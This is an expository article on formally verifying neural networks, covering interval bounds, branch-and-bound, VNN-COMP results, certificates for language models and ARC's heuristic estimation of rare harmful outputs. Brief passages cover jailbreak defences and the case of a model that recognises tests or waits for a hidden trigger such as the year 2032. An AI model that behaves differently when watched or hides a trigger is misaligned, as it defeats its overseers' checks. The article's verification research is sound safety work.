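Each neuron computes a total and replaces it with zero if it is negative. Many networks use this function, called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Suppose *x*₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. Then *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Neither total can be negative, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ have the same ranges. The output cannot be lower than 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.3 or higher than 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.1.

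With only a few additions, the interval calculation therefore proves that *y* is above 0 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. It is too loose to prove that *y* is above 0.4, although that is also true. Both totals are positive throughout the region, so *x*₁ cancels out and *y* = 2*x*₂ + 0.5, which ranges only from 0.5 to 0.9. The interval calculation gives a wider range because it treats the neurons separately, in effect allowing *x*₁ to be 0.4 in one neuron and 0.6 in the other.

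Any property proved with interval bounds is true, but the method can fail to prove some true properties. In a deep network, the overestimate in each layer's range carries into the next, and the final range may be too wide to be useful.

One remedy is to cut the region into pieces and bound each piece separately. If the pieces of *x*₁'s range have width *w*, the lower bound on *y* in this example is 0.5 − *w*. Halving the range raises the bound from 0.3 to exactly 0.4, which is not quite enough to prove that *y* is above 0.4. Quartering it raises the bound to 0.45, which is enough. Proving that *y* is above 0.49 takes 21 pieces. This works well for two inputs, but a small colour photograph has about 3,000, and halving the range of each one once would produce 2³⁰⁰⁰ pieces.

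The other remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of numbers, so that terms such as *x*₁ can cancel. This gives the exact range here because neither neuron ever switches off, but the method becomes harder when one of them might switch off.

### Exact search

Suppose *x*₁ now lies between 0 and 0.2, like *x*₂. The total *x*₁ − *x*₂ then ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, so the second neuron is active for some inputs and not for others, and no single linear formula describes *y*. Intervals again give a lower bound of 0.3.

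A prover can do better by replacing the neuron with a straight line that is never below it. For any total *z* between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, *z*) is at most *z*/2 + 0.1. Putting this into the formula for *y* gives

$$y \;\ge\; (x_1+x_2)-\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)-0.1+0.5 \;=\; \tfrac12x_1+\tfrac32x_2+0.4 \;\ge\; 0.4.$$

To get the exact answer, the prover has to consider two cases. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the neuron is active and *y* = 2*x*₂ + 0.5. If not, the neuron outputs zero and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 0.5. In both cases *y* is at least 0.5, which is the true minimum.

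Branch-and-bound combines these steps. The prover first calculates a bound that is quick to compute for the whole region and stops if that proves the property. Otherwise it searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the problem in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by assuming a neuron is active in one half and inactive in the other, and repeats the process on each half. It can drop any part where the bound proves the property, so it may need very few splits. But if no bound proves the property until every neuron has been split, *n* neurons that could be active or inactive produce 2ⁿ cases, which is about a billion for 30 neurons.

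Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding such properties exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A fast method that worked on every network could therefore be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems, many in scheduling and logic, for which nobody has found a fast method in half a century.

The logic puzzle known as 3-SAT shows where the difficulty comes from. The task is to set a list of variables to true or false so that every one of a list of conditions holds, where a typical condition is "*a* or *b* or not *c*". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, that condition fails only when *a* and *b* are 0 and *c* is 1. The neuron max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in every other, so a network with one such neuron for each condition can count the failures by adding up their outputs. A few more neurons can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor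 1, since max(0, *x*) − max(0, 2*x* − 1) is zero at both of those values and positive between them. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some permitted input makes the count zero. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the count is at least 1 for every permitted input to such a network could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and the networks people train may not be among them. Exact search on a ReLU network also always finishes eventually, whereas no procedure can always give an answer to an undecidable problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four provers solved all 100 puzzles in a test set of this type, with up to 100 variables each.

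Verification has progressed considerably on one early example, ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. A prototype used 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. *Reluplex* could handle these networks, which were about ten times larger than those earlier methods could manage. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex extends a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities. It temporarily lets a neuron's input and output be inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies as it runs, and splits into cases only when necessary. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three provers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

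### Robustness around one example

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, each with a physical meaning, so engineers can describe a region such as "the other aircraft is far away" in numbers. Nobody can describe the region of all photographs that show a pedestrian. For image classifiers, researchers therefore usually try to prove local robustness, which means that the network gives one chosen example the same label after any sufficiently small change. If *x*⁰ is the example and ε is the most that any of its pixel values may change, the property is

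$$\forall x:\; \max_i |x_i-x^0_i|\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{label}(f(x))=\text{label}(f(x^0)).$$

This property is popular largely for practical reasons. Researchers can turn any collection of labelled photographs into thousands of proof problems. The property also directly addresses adversarial inputs, which first made people worry about image classifiers. Small regions are also easier to prove things about, because if no pixel can change much, most neurons stay active or stay inactive throughout the region, and the prover has to split only the rest into cases.

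The region contains too many pictures to test, but it excludes nearly all other photographs of the same object. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, uses 3,072 colour values for each picture, and each value has 256 possible settings. If every value may move by up to two settings (ε = 2/255), the region around one photograph contains up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, of the roughly 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures of that size. Moving the camera slightly usually produces a picture outside the region, because it changes many pixels by far more than two settings. One benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues, for networks that recognise indoor objects, does cover camera movement, but only of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree.

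A robust network can still give wrong labels, so researchers report certified accuracy. This is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which a prover has shown that no small change to the picture can change the label.

Networks seldom have high certified accuracy unless their developers train them for it. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six classifiers with a method that penalises both ordinary adversarial failures and failures that interval bounds cannot rule out. This pushes the network towards weights for which these crude bounds work. His best CIFAR-10 network for ε = 2/255 labels 83.5% of test pictures correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0%. When he allowed changes four times as large, the figures for the same design fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. On a harder collection with 200 classes, his networks labelled about 41%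 of pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of about 28%, even though each value could change by only one setting.

Classifiers that weren't trained for provable robustness have exceeded 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for years, so the loss in accuracy is large. The need for proof probably doesn't explain all of that loss, because any robust network has to do without the useful but easily altered patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, even if nobody tries to prove it robust.

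The provers also account for some of the shortfall. Kaulen trained a wider version of his best CIFAR-10 network, which labelled slightly more pictures correctly (85.4%) but had a lower certified accuracy (60.3%). The prover ran out of time on 14.3% of the test pictures for the wider network, even with more than 15 minutes for each, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. If every undecided case were robust, the wider network's certified accuracy would be 74.6% and the narrower one's 72.6%. The wider network may therefore be more robust than the narrower one.

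### What provers can handle

VNN-COMP, the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, has taken place every year since 2020. Anyone may propose networks and properties, and the organisers run all the provers on hardware of equal cost. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that the 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 main sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 provers and 24 main sets, with 3,373 problems in all.

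The winner, α,β-CROWN, carries linear formulas through the network on graphics processors and uses branch-and-bound where those are not enough. It settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Almost a third of the problems came from a single set about very small text classifiers. It settled every problem in that set and 91% of the rest. These figures do not show how often a prover would succeed on a network chosen at random, because the people who propose a set also choose its problems, and several leave out problems that are too easy. Results on seven of the sets show how much the difficulty varies.

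| Networks | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Text classifiers for chatbot safety | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu collision advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
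| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved every property of it. But some of those properties let only a single pixel change, so a prover can determine whether most of the neurons will be on or off. The vision transformers have about two thousand times fewer weights, yet more than a third of their problems stayed undecided. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so a prover can't divide its behaviour into a list of linear cases as it can with ReLU neurons. The proposers had already made these transformers easier to analyse by limiting them to two or three layers and replacing one of the standard steps. The resulting networks label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

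The first row of the table contains only a few properties, but they matter for the larger question because they are not local. Each concerns a network that certifies a controller as safe, and the prover must consider every state the controlled machine can be in within stated limits. This is possible because two to six numbers describe the state. For a system with so few inputs, engineers can get a guarantee that covers all of its normal operation, although the guarantee depends on the formulas for how the machine moves.

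### Trusting the prover

The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The judges rejected at least one answer from eight of the 13 provers, because the answer was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN lost points once, on a set its own developers had built to catch mistakes by hiding counterexamples where the usual searches miss them.

Such mistakes are hard to detect where nobody knows the right answer. A prover called ACT returned "proved" for all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. That may be a real advance, but a prover that returned "proved" every time might have scored just as well, because the proposers had already removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples. The judges also rejected ten of ACT's answers on other sets.

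Rounding is a subtler problem. Many provers reason about exact numbers, but the computer running the network rounds after almost every step, so a property they prove may not hold when the network runs. Some tools account for rounding, including PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor.

A small, separate program could catch all these errors by checking a proof written out by the prover, as is common in software verification. VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues list this as a longer-term goal. For now, people trust a prover's results largely because it has done well in tests, which is the kind of evidence a proof was supposed to replace. For example, two researchers produced the 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, in two months by having Anthropic's coding assistant write the program. The main reason to trust its results is its impressive record of settling 3,108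 problems without a single rejected answer.

### Language models

Llama 3 8B, the model whose arithmetic Nikankin and colleagues studied, has about 58 times as many weights as VGG-16 and more than 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers that α,β-CROWN could not finish verifying. Some other open models have 70 billion weights, and the leading developers do not publish the sizes of theirs. Researchers have nevertheless certified several properties of language models in the past two years, though the certificates vary greatly in what they cover.

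Some certificates concern only a small network attached to a language model. In the text-classifier problems from VNN-COMP, a language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 neurons then determines, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The researchers reworded each sentence in many ways, drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists, and asked whether the small network gives the same answer throughout the box. It did in 418 of 1,080 cases. A counterexample inside a box may not correspond to any real sentence. The proof does not examine how the language model produces the lists, so it does not cover a new rewording whose list falls outside the box.

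Other methods avoid analysing the weights. Randomized smoothing runs the network many times on an input, adding random noise each time, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and one answer comes up at least 99% of the time, a theorem guarantees that no change to the input of total size less than about 2.3σ can alter which answer is most common. The size of the network affects only the computation needed for each run. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls this the most scalable method of certification, but notes that it takes tens to hundreds of thousands of runs for each input, which is impractical for large models. The guarantee covers the most common answer, not the answer from any single run, and because the 99% is estimated from samples, it holds only with a stated level of confidence.

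SmoothLLM applies a related idea to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. It alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the responses, on the theory that small changes are more likely to disrupt a jailbreak than an ordinary question. Its original guarantee assumed that every jailbreak stops working once some number *k* of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this on two types of attack and found that their success rate fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. The paper derives a new guarantee from a weaker assumption, that an attack with *k* altered characters fails with at least a certain probability. Even if the mathematics is sound, this assumption is based on measurements of known attacks and may not hold for new ones.

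*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019, to certify facts about its attention heads. These components determine which earlier words the model draws on when processing a word. Other researchers had identified two heads in the first layer that detect repeated names. For 60 sentences with a repeated name, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each head's strongest focus would stay on the same word if the numbers representing the words changed slightly. At the smallest change they tried, they could certify this for one head in all 60 sentences and for the other in only one sentence. Looking at the sentences individually had not revealed this difference.

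The changes in these experiments are very small. For BERT-tiny, another old and small model, the paper estimates that changes of about this size are 3–7% of what it would take to turn one word into its nearest neighbour. No typed text can produce any of the altered inputs, so each certificate covers only one real sentence. The paper also gives certificates for the deeper layers and the model's final output, but the margin for error there comes partly from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor. A fully proved margin is available, but the paper uses the sampled one because it is tighter, so those results are strong evidence but not quite proofs. On a version of GPT-2 about three times larger, the method took about 45 minutes per example and certified 41% of cases, while a search for counterexamples suggested that the property might hold in up to 91%.

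The certificates for the largest models each cover a single prompt. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (often a word or part of a word), and so to each possible response. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the total probability of the responses that pass an automatic check, such as a scan for insecure code. The program builds a tree of partial responses and always extends the most probable one. Suppose it has found complete responses with a total probability of 0.62 that pass the check and others with a total of 0.03 that fail. The remaining 0.35 could pass or fail, so the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.62 and 0.97. If the developer requires 0.99, the program can stop, because it has proved that the prompt is too risky.

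Proving risk in this way is much easier than proving safety. At a threshold of 0.99, the program can show that a prompt is risky by finding failing responses with a combined probability of just over 1%, but to show that it is safe, it must find acceptable responses with a combined probability of 99%. If a model had only two equally likely ways to continue at each of 20 points, it would have about a million equally likely responses, and the program would have to check nearly all of them to prove safety. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore emphasise the risky prompts. On open models with between 4 and 70 billion weights, they identified up to 7.6 times as many as a method based on random sampling did with the same budget. They also randomly sampled prompts from an adversarial collection and concluded, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the collection was risky for every model and task they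 tried.

These results can help a developer decide whether to release a model, and they hold for models far larger than any in VNN-COMP. They are possible because the method handles one prompt at a time, but this also means that each certificate covers only one prompt. The certificate is also only as good as the check, which may itself be a trained classifier.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

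Provers such as α,β-CROWN use almost no knowledge of how a particular network performs its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated whether such knowledge could make proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They wanted to prove a lower limit on accuracy over all possible inputs. Unlike local robustness, this is a global property, but it only limits the number of mistakes and does not rule them out.

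There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so the simplest proof is to try them all. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the exact average accuracy, 99.92%. But every additional number in the list multiplies the work by at least 64, which is why the researchers stopped at four.

They then studied the weights to learn how the networks work. The attention head gives a number about 3.4 times more attention for each increase of 1 in its size, and the network then outputs roughly the number that received the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

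This explanation greatly reduces the number of cases a proof has to check. The network adds up contributions from the numbers it reads, so a mixture of different distracting numbers can do no more harm than the worst of them repeated. The proof therefore only has to examine lists with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last in the list and one distraction) and allow for the small effects of order. It takes about 34 million operations, some four million times fewer than trying every input, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. The saving grows with the length of the list. Going from four numbers to ten multiplies the number of possible inputs by about 69 billion, but the work in this proof by only about six.

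The shortest proofs also rely on the explanation of how the head weighs and copies numbers, so they don't need to check even these lists one by one. They take around 2 million operations, but the best of them guarantees an accuracy of only about 70%. Leaving out one refinement halves that to 35% and saves almost no computation. Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and that the guarantee was better when the explanation was more faithful to what the weights do.

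A proof can also measure how good an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose, and credits Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) with extending the method. An explanation that sounds convincing but leaves out something important will yield either a long proof or a weak guarantee. This test is stricter than the usual one, in which researchers remove the parts of a network that are unimportant according to the explanation and check whether the network still works.

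The unexplained parts of a network are the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. When Gross and colleagues deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on the order of the numbers, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so that part does nothing useful in practice. A proof must still allow for the worst it could do on any input, together with the worst that every other unexplained part could do at the same time.

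These allowances add up quickly. Suppose a network contains 10,000 small unexplained terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they largely cancel and their total is usually no more than about 1. A proof that uses no other information about them has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues call these "structureless" errors and identify the way the errors compound from one component to the next as a key obstacle. The networks in their experiment had one layer, whereas a language model has dozens, and its behaviour may come from thousands of partial rules, as the work on arithmetic suggests. Even the proof that needs less computation would need a great deal at that scale, because the amount rises with the cube of the vocabulary size, and the cube of 100,000 is 10¹⁵.

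It is very unlikely that 10,000 unrelated errors would all push the output the same way. Assuming that they do not would give a far better figure for the network's accuracy, but that figure would be an estimate rather than a proof.

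## Heuristic estimates between proof and testing

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, thinks estimates of this kind should replace proofs about large networks. Its researchers would start by assuming that the parts of a network are unrelated, calculate how often the network will do something harmful, and correct the figure whenever someone finds a connection between the parts. They call this a heuristic argument. It is explicit enough for a computer to carry out, but unlike a valid proof, it can be overturned by a new argument.

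### Counting twin primes

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduces the idea with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. As of 2022, nobody had proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but mathematicians could estimate quite accurately how many there are below a given limit.

A number near *x* is prime with a probability of about 1/ln *x*. If nobody knows how two events *A* and *B* are related, the presumption of independence is to estimate

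$$P(A \text{ and } B) \approx P(A)\,P(B)$$

and to revise the estimate if someone finds a relation. This gives *x* and *x* + 2 a probability of about 1/ln² *x* of both being prime. Adding up these probabilities for every number below a million predicts about 6,250 pairs.

The two events are related, because *x* and *x* + 2 are either both odd or both even. Both are odd half the time, not the quarter of the time that independence implies, so the estimate should double. Neither is a multiple of 3 a third of the time, whereas independence implies four ninths, so the estimate should fall by a quarter. The correction for 5 is a factor of 15/16, and the factors for larger primes approach 1. Together, these corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.32, to roughly 8,250, compared with a true count of 8,169.

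The same starting assumption fails badly for *x* and *x* + 1. It again predicts about 6,250 pairs of primes below a million, and assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many. But one number in each pair is even, so the only pair of primes is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probabilities in a heuristic argument cover only chance, not the possibility that somebody has overlooked a connection.

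Heuristic arguments have a good record in number theory. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites one that Erdős and Ulam published for Fermat's last theorem in 1971, more than twenty years before Andrew Wiles proved the theorem. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for over 75% of the conjectures, though they warn that they were judging their own arguments without a formal standard. Number theory may also be a more favourable case than AI, because an AI system could be designed to look harmless.

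### Three features in a network

Suppose a language model gives a harmful answer only when three internal features (recognisable patterns of activity in the network) are active at once. Each is active on 1% of inputs. If they are independent, the model gives the harmful answer on 0.01³ of inputs, or one in a million. If someone discovers that two of the features always occur together, those two count as one, and the estimate rises to 0.01², or one in 10,000. For a model that answers ten million requests a day, this raises the expected number of harmful answers from 10 a day to 1,000.

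At the lower rate, ordinary testing would probably find no harmful answers. The chance that 10,000 random tests include none is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 99%. At the higher rate the chance is still about 37%, so finding none is weak evidence about which rate is correct.

Testers can learn much more from the same 10,000 runs if they also record the features. Each feature will be active about 100 times, enough to estimate its rate to within about 10%, and the product of three independent rates to within about 17%. The linked pair will also stand out, because its two features will coincide about 100 times, whereas two unrelated features would coincide about once. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a more extreme example, in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions that each hold once in a million inputs. About three million samples are enough to estimate the catastrophe's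 probability at 10⁻¹⁸, whereas observing it would take around 10¹⁸ samples.

ARC ultimately wants to rely on samples of a model's behaviour even less than this. It calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it comes from the structure of the network and never assumes that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Suppose an analysis of the weights suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Someone relying on sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because the analysis provides no reason to expect the same output on other inputs. This makes sense for a model that might recognise a test and behave differently, though it would be unreasonable for a simple device such as a thermostat. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects its weights to contain a reason,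 and the estimator should move to 1 only once it has that reason.

### What a good estimator has to do

Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it and returns a best guess of its value. A proof checker can't confirm a claim until it receives a valid proof, and after that further arguments don't matter. The estimator always returns a number, and it may have to combine arguments for raising that number with arguments for lowering it.

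The proposed heuristic estimator should have six properties. Let Ẽ(*X*) be its estimate of *X*. The estimate of a known constant should be that constant, and estimates should be linear, so that Ẽ(*aX* + *bY*) = *a*Ẽ(*X*) + *b*Ẽ(*Y*). Given a proof that *X* is at least zero, Ẽ(*X*) should also be at least zero. Adding irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering arguments. If no argument connects *X* and *Y*, then Ẽ(*XY*) should equal Ẽ(*X*)Ẽ(*Y*).

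In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all of these requirements, though they look modest. One simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best provable lower and upper bounds. Suppose *A* and *B* are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint rule gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of one half. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must be true.

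ARC later tried to formally define the requirement that an estimator's errors be unpredictable, but it rejected the definition it tried and left the question open.

Christiano and colleagues do not require each new argument to improve the estimate, because a valid argument can make it worse. For example, when estimating the number of twin primes, noticing that both numbers must be odd multiplies the original estimate by 2, which is further from the correct factor of 1.32 than making no correction. Correcting for divisibility by 3 then lowers the factor to 1.5, and later corrections bring it closer to 1.32.

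### Estimating rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested a simple version of the idea on transformers with one, two and four layers and a hidden size of 512. They gave the models eight kinds of random text, such as Spanish words or hexadecimal digits, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They chose tokens with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion runs for each model and kind of text. They limited each estimation method to roughly 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would rarely find the token.

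The independence-based method records the model's internal state just before the model picks a token, for 65,536 different inputs. It splits each state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs, treats the parts as independent, and joins every first part to every second part. This produces about 4.3 billion artificial states, and the method counts how many of them would yield a given token.

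Two competing methods search for inputs that produce the token. They test promising inputs more often than they would naturally occur, then give each success less weight to correct for this. If a kind of input is tested 1,000 times as often as it would naturally occur, each success with it counts as a thousandth of a success. One method adjusts each position in the text separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole texts.

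The table shows each method's average error score. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The constant guess, which is the same for every token, represents ordinary sampling.

| Layers | Constant guess | Independence | Search by position | Search by random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
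| 4 | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

The method that assumed independence did better than ordinary sampling but worse than both searches. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, it improved and then levelled off at a score still worse than the searches, which suggests that the assumption itself was at fault. The method also could not correct the assumption after someone noticed a connection, so the experiment tested only the starting point of ARC's programme.

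The scores make all the methods look somewhat better than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates using the true rates, which nobody would know in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. The searches often found no example of the rarest tokens and returned zero, while the independence method overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens. Their own method, which approaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones, was usually more accurate when errors in either direction counted about equally. The independence method did better when underestimates counted much more heavily. A method that tends to overestimate may therefore be the better choice for someone checking a model for catastrophes.

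Another reason ARC looks beyond searching is that a search can count failures only if it finds inputs that trigger them. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Wu and Hilton compare this problem with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input into a string of bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen string is practically impossible, but estimating the string's probability is easy if one treats the bits as random.

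### Random networks and random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. The principle is that for any network design, some mechanistic estimator is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation, provided it is given a suitable explanation of the network that is roughly no longer than the list of weights. ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, because an explanation for a single question could simply contain the answer.

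The best results so far are for untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating such a network's average output over random inputs without running the network on any input. The networks studied had 256 neurons in each layer, with every neuron feeding every neuron in the next layer.

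The method starts with a mathematical description of the inputs and works out what it implies for each layer in turn. This is easy for one neuron. If the total input to a ReLU neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average from 100 random runs would typically give an error of about 0.06. In a whole network the neurons' outputs are correlated, so the method also tracks correlations between pairs of neurons, and versions that use more compute track them among groups of three or four. It mostly leaves out relations among larger groups, much as the basic argument about primes leaves out relations between *x* and *x* + 2.

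For networks with two hidden layers, the best versions beat random sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same computation. With four hidden layers the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the method fell behind sampling once it tracked groups of four, although the theory predicts that it would win again in wider networks. (These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current programs spend most of their actual running time on overheads.)

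The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the four-layer networks so that the average output was the probability of crossing a threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, the method had a typical error below 30% on events with a probability of around one in 570,000. Sampling with that many runs would be less accurate than guessing zero.

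Wu and colleagues also conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any other way of estimating such quantities, if it has access to how the network was trained. They admit that this is bold. If they are right, someone could, for example, estimate how often one chess network beats another by analysing their strategies, without having them play.

### Surprise accounting

Anyone who relies on an explanation of a network needs a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* sets out Hilton's proposal, which is to measure how surprising a fact remains once someone has the explanation, and to add whatever was surprising about the explanation itself:

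$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

Both are measured in bits. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit and ten heads in a row carry ten.

Hilton's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, each "true" is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total is 256 bits. An explanation could start with the last gate, which is an OR and so outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. Specifying the gate takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND, and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits. The new total is about 107.25 bits.

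The circuit also has a pattern in its NOT gates. Describing it takes another 15 bits and saves only slightly more, so the total only falls to 107.17 bits. But it leads to a further pattern, in which each AND in the top half of the circuit corresponds to an OR in the bottom half and vice versa. Describing this takes 7 more bits and shows that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. Since one of two opposites is always true, no surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits. Unlike the earlier explanations, this one is also a proof.

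The same accounting can show that the estimate for the three features is missing something. Suppose 10,000 tests produce two harmful answers. If all three features are independent, the chance of exactly two is about one in 20,000, which is 14.3 bits of surprise. If two of the features always occur together, the chance is about 18%, or 2.4 bits. Specifying which of the three possible pairs is linked takes another 1.6 bits, for a total of about 4 bits, so the second explanation is much better.

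Surprise accounting also suggests when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC would compare the total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, and if the two match, there is no reason to expect a better one. Sometimes the best explanation may be a long table, as when a network has memorised a list of facts. ARC has also made a heuristic estimate of the accuracy of the small list-reading transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, and reports that this estimate came much closer to the true figure than the proofs did.

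### Connections that nobody finds

An estimate can be badly wrong because it leaves out one connection, and checking the features in pairs may not reveal it. Suppose each pair of the three features is active together on one in 10,000 inputs, exactly as independence predicts, but the third feature is active every time the other two are. Every pairwise check will pass, yet the true rate of harmful answers is one in 10,000 instead of the estimated one in a million.

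ARC replies that such failures always have a reason. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by an ARC researcher, heuristic arguments can be wrong, but when one fails, a more sophisticated argument explains the failure and corrects the estimate. That may be true, but it helps only people who have found the better argument. ARC hopes to search for structure so thoroughly that little of importance remains undiscovered, but nobody yet knows how to tell when a search has been thorough enough.

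The methods are also far from working on deployed models. A four-layer network in the 2026 experiments has about 330,000 random weights, while Llama 3 8B has roughly 24,000 times as many, and they are trained. Training adds the kind of structure that the method ignores. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a very small network to imitate another, this worked slightly less well than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees do not cover partly trained networks. ARC has launched a contest to improve the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*), but it also uses random networks.

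Wu and Hilton's experiments used trained models, but the harmful "behaviour" was a single token, and the input tokens were random and independent of each other. Real conversations are not like that, and ARC has spent very little time on realistic inputs, according to the *Mike's-Eye View*. It argues that samples are a safe way to learn what people ask a model, because nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to fool anyone. Somebody must also define the catastrophe whose probability the method estimates. Wu and Hilton suggest using another model's verdict, which would bring back the problems of a learned specification.

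A network may also have structure that nobody can find by studying its weights. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its finished code shows nothing useful beyond how it responds to inputs. The *Mike's-Eye View* concedes that analysing the weights of a network scrambled like this would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it forms. It thinks this would take no more computation than the training itself, so the total would at most about double. But the *Mike's-Eye View* admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and says continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

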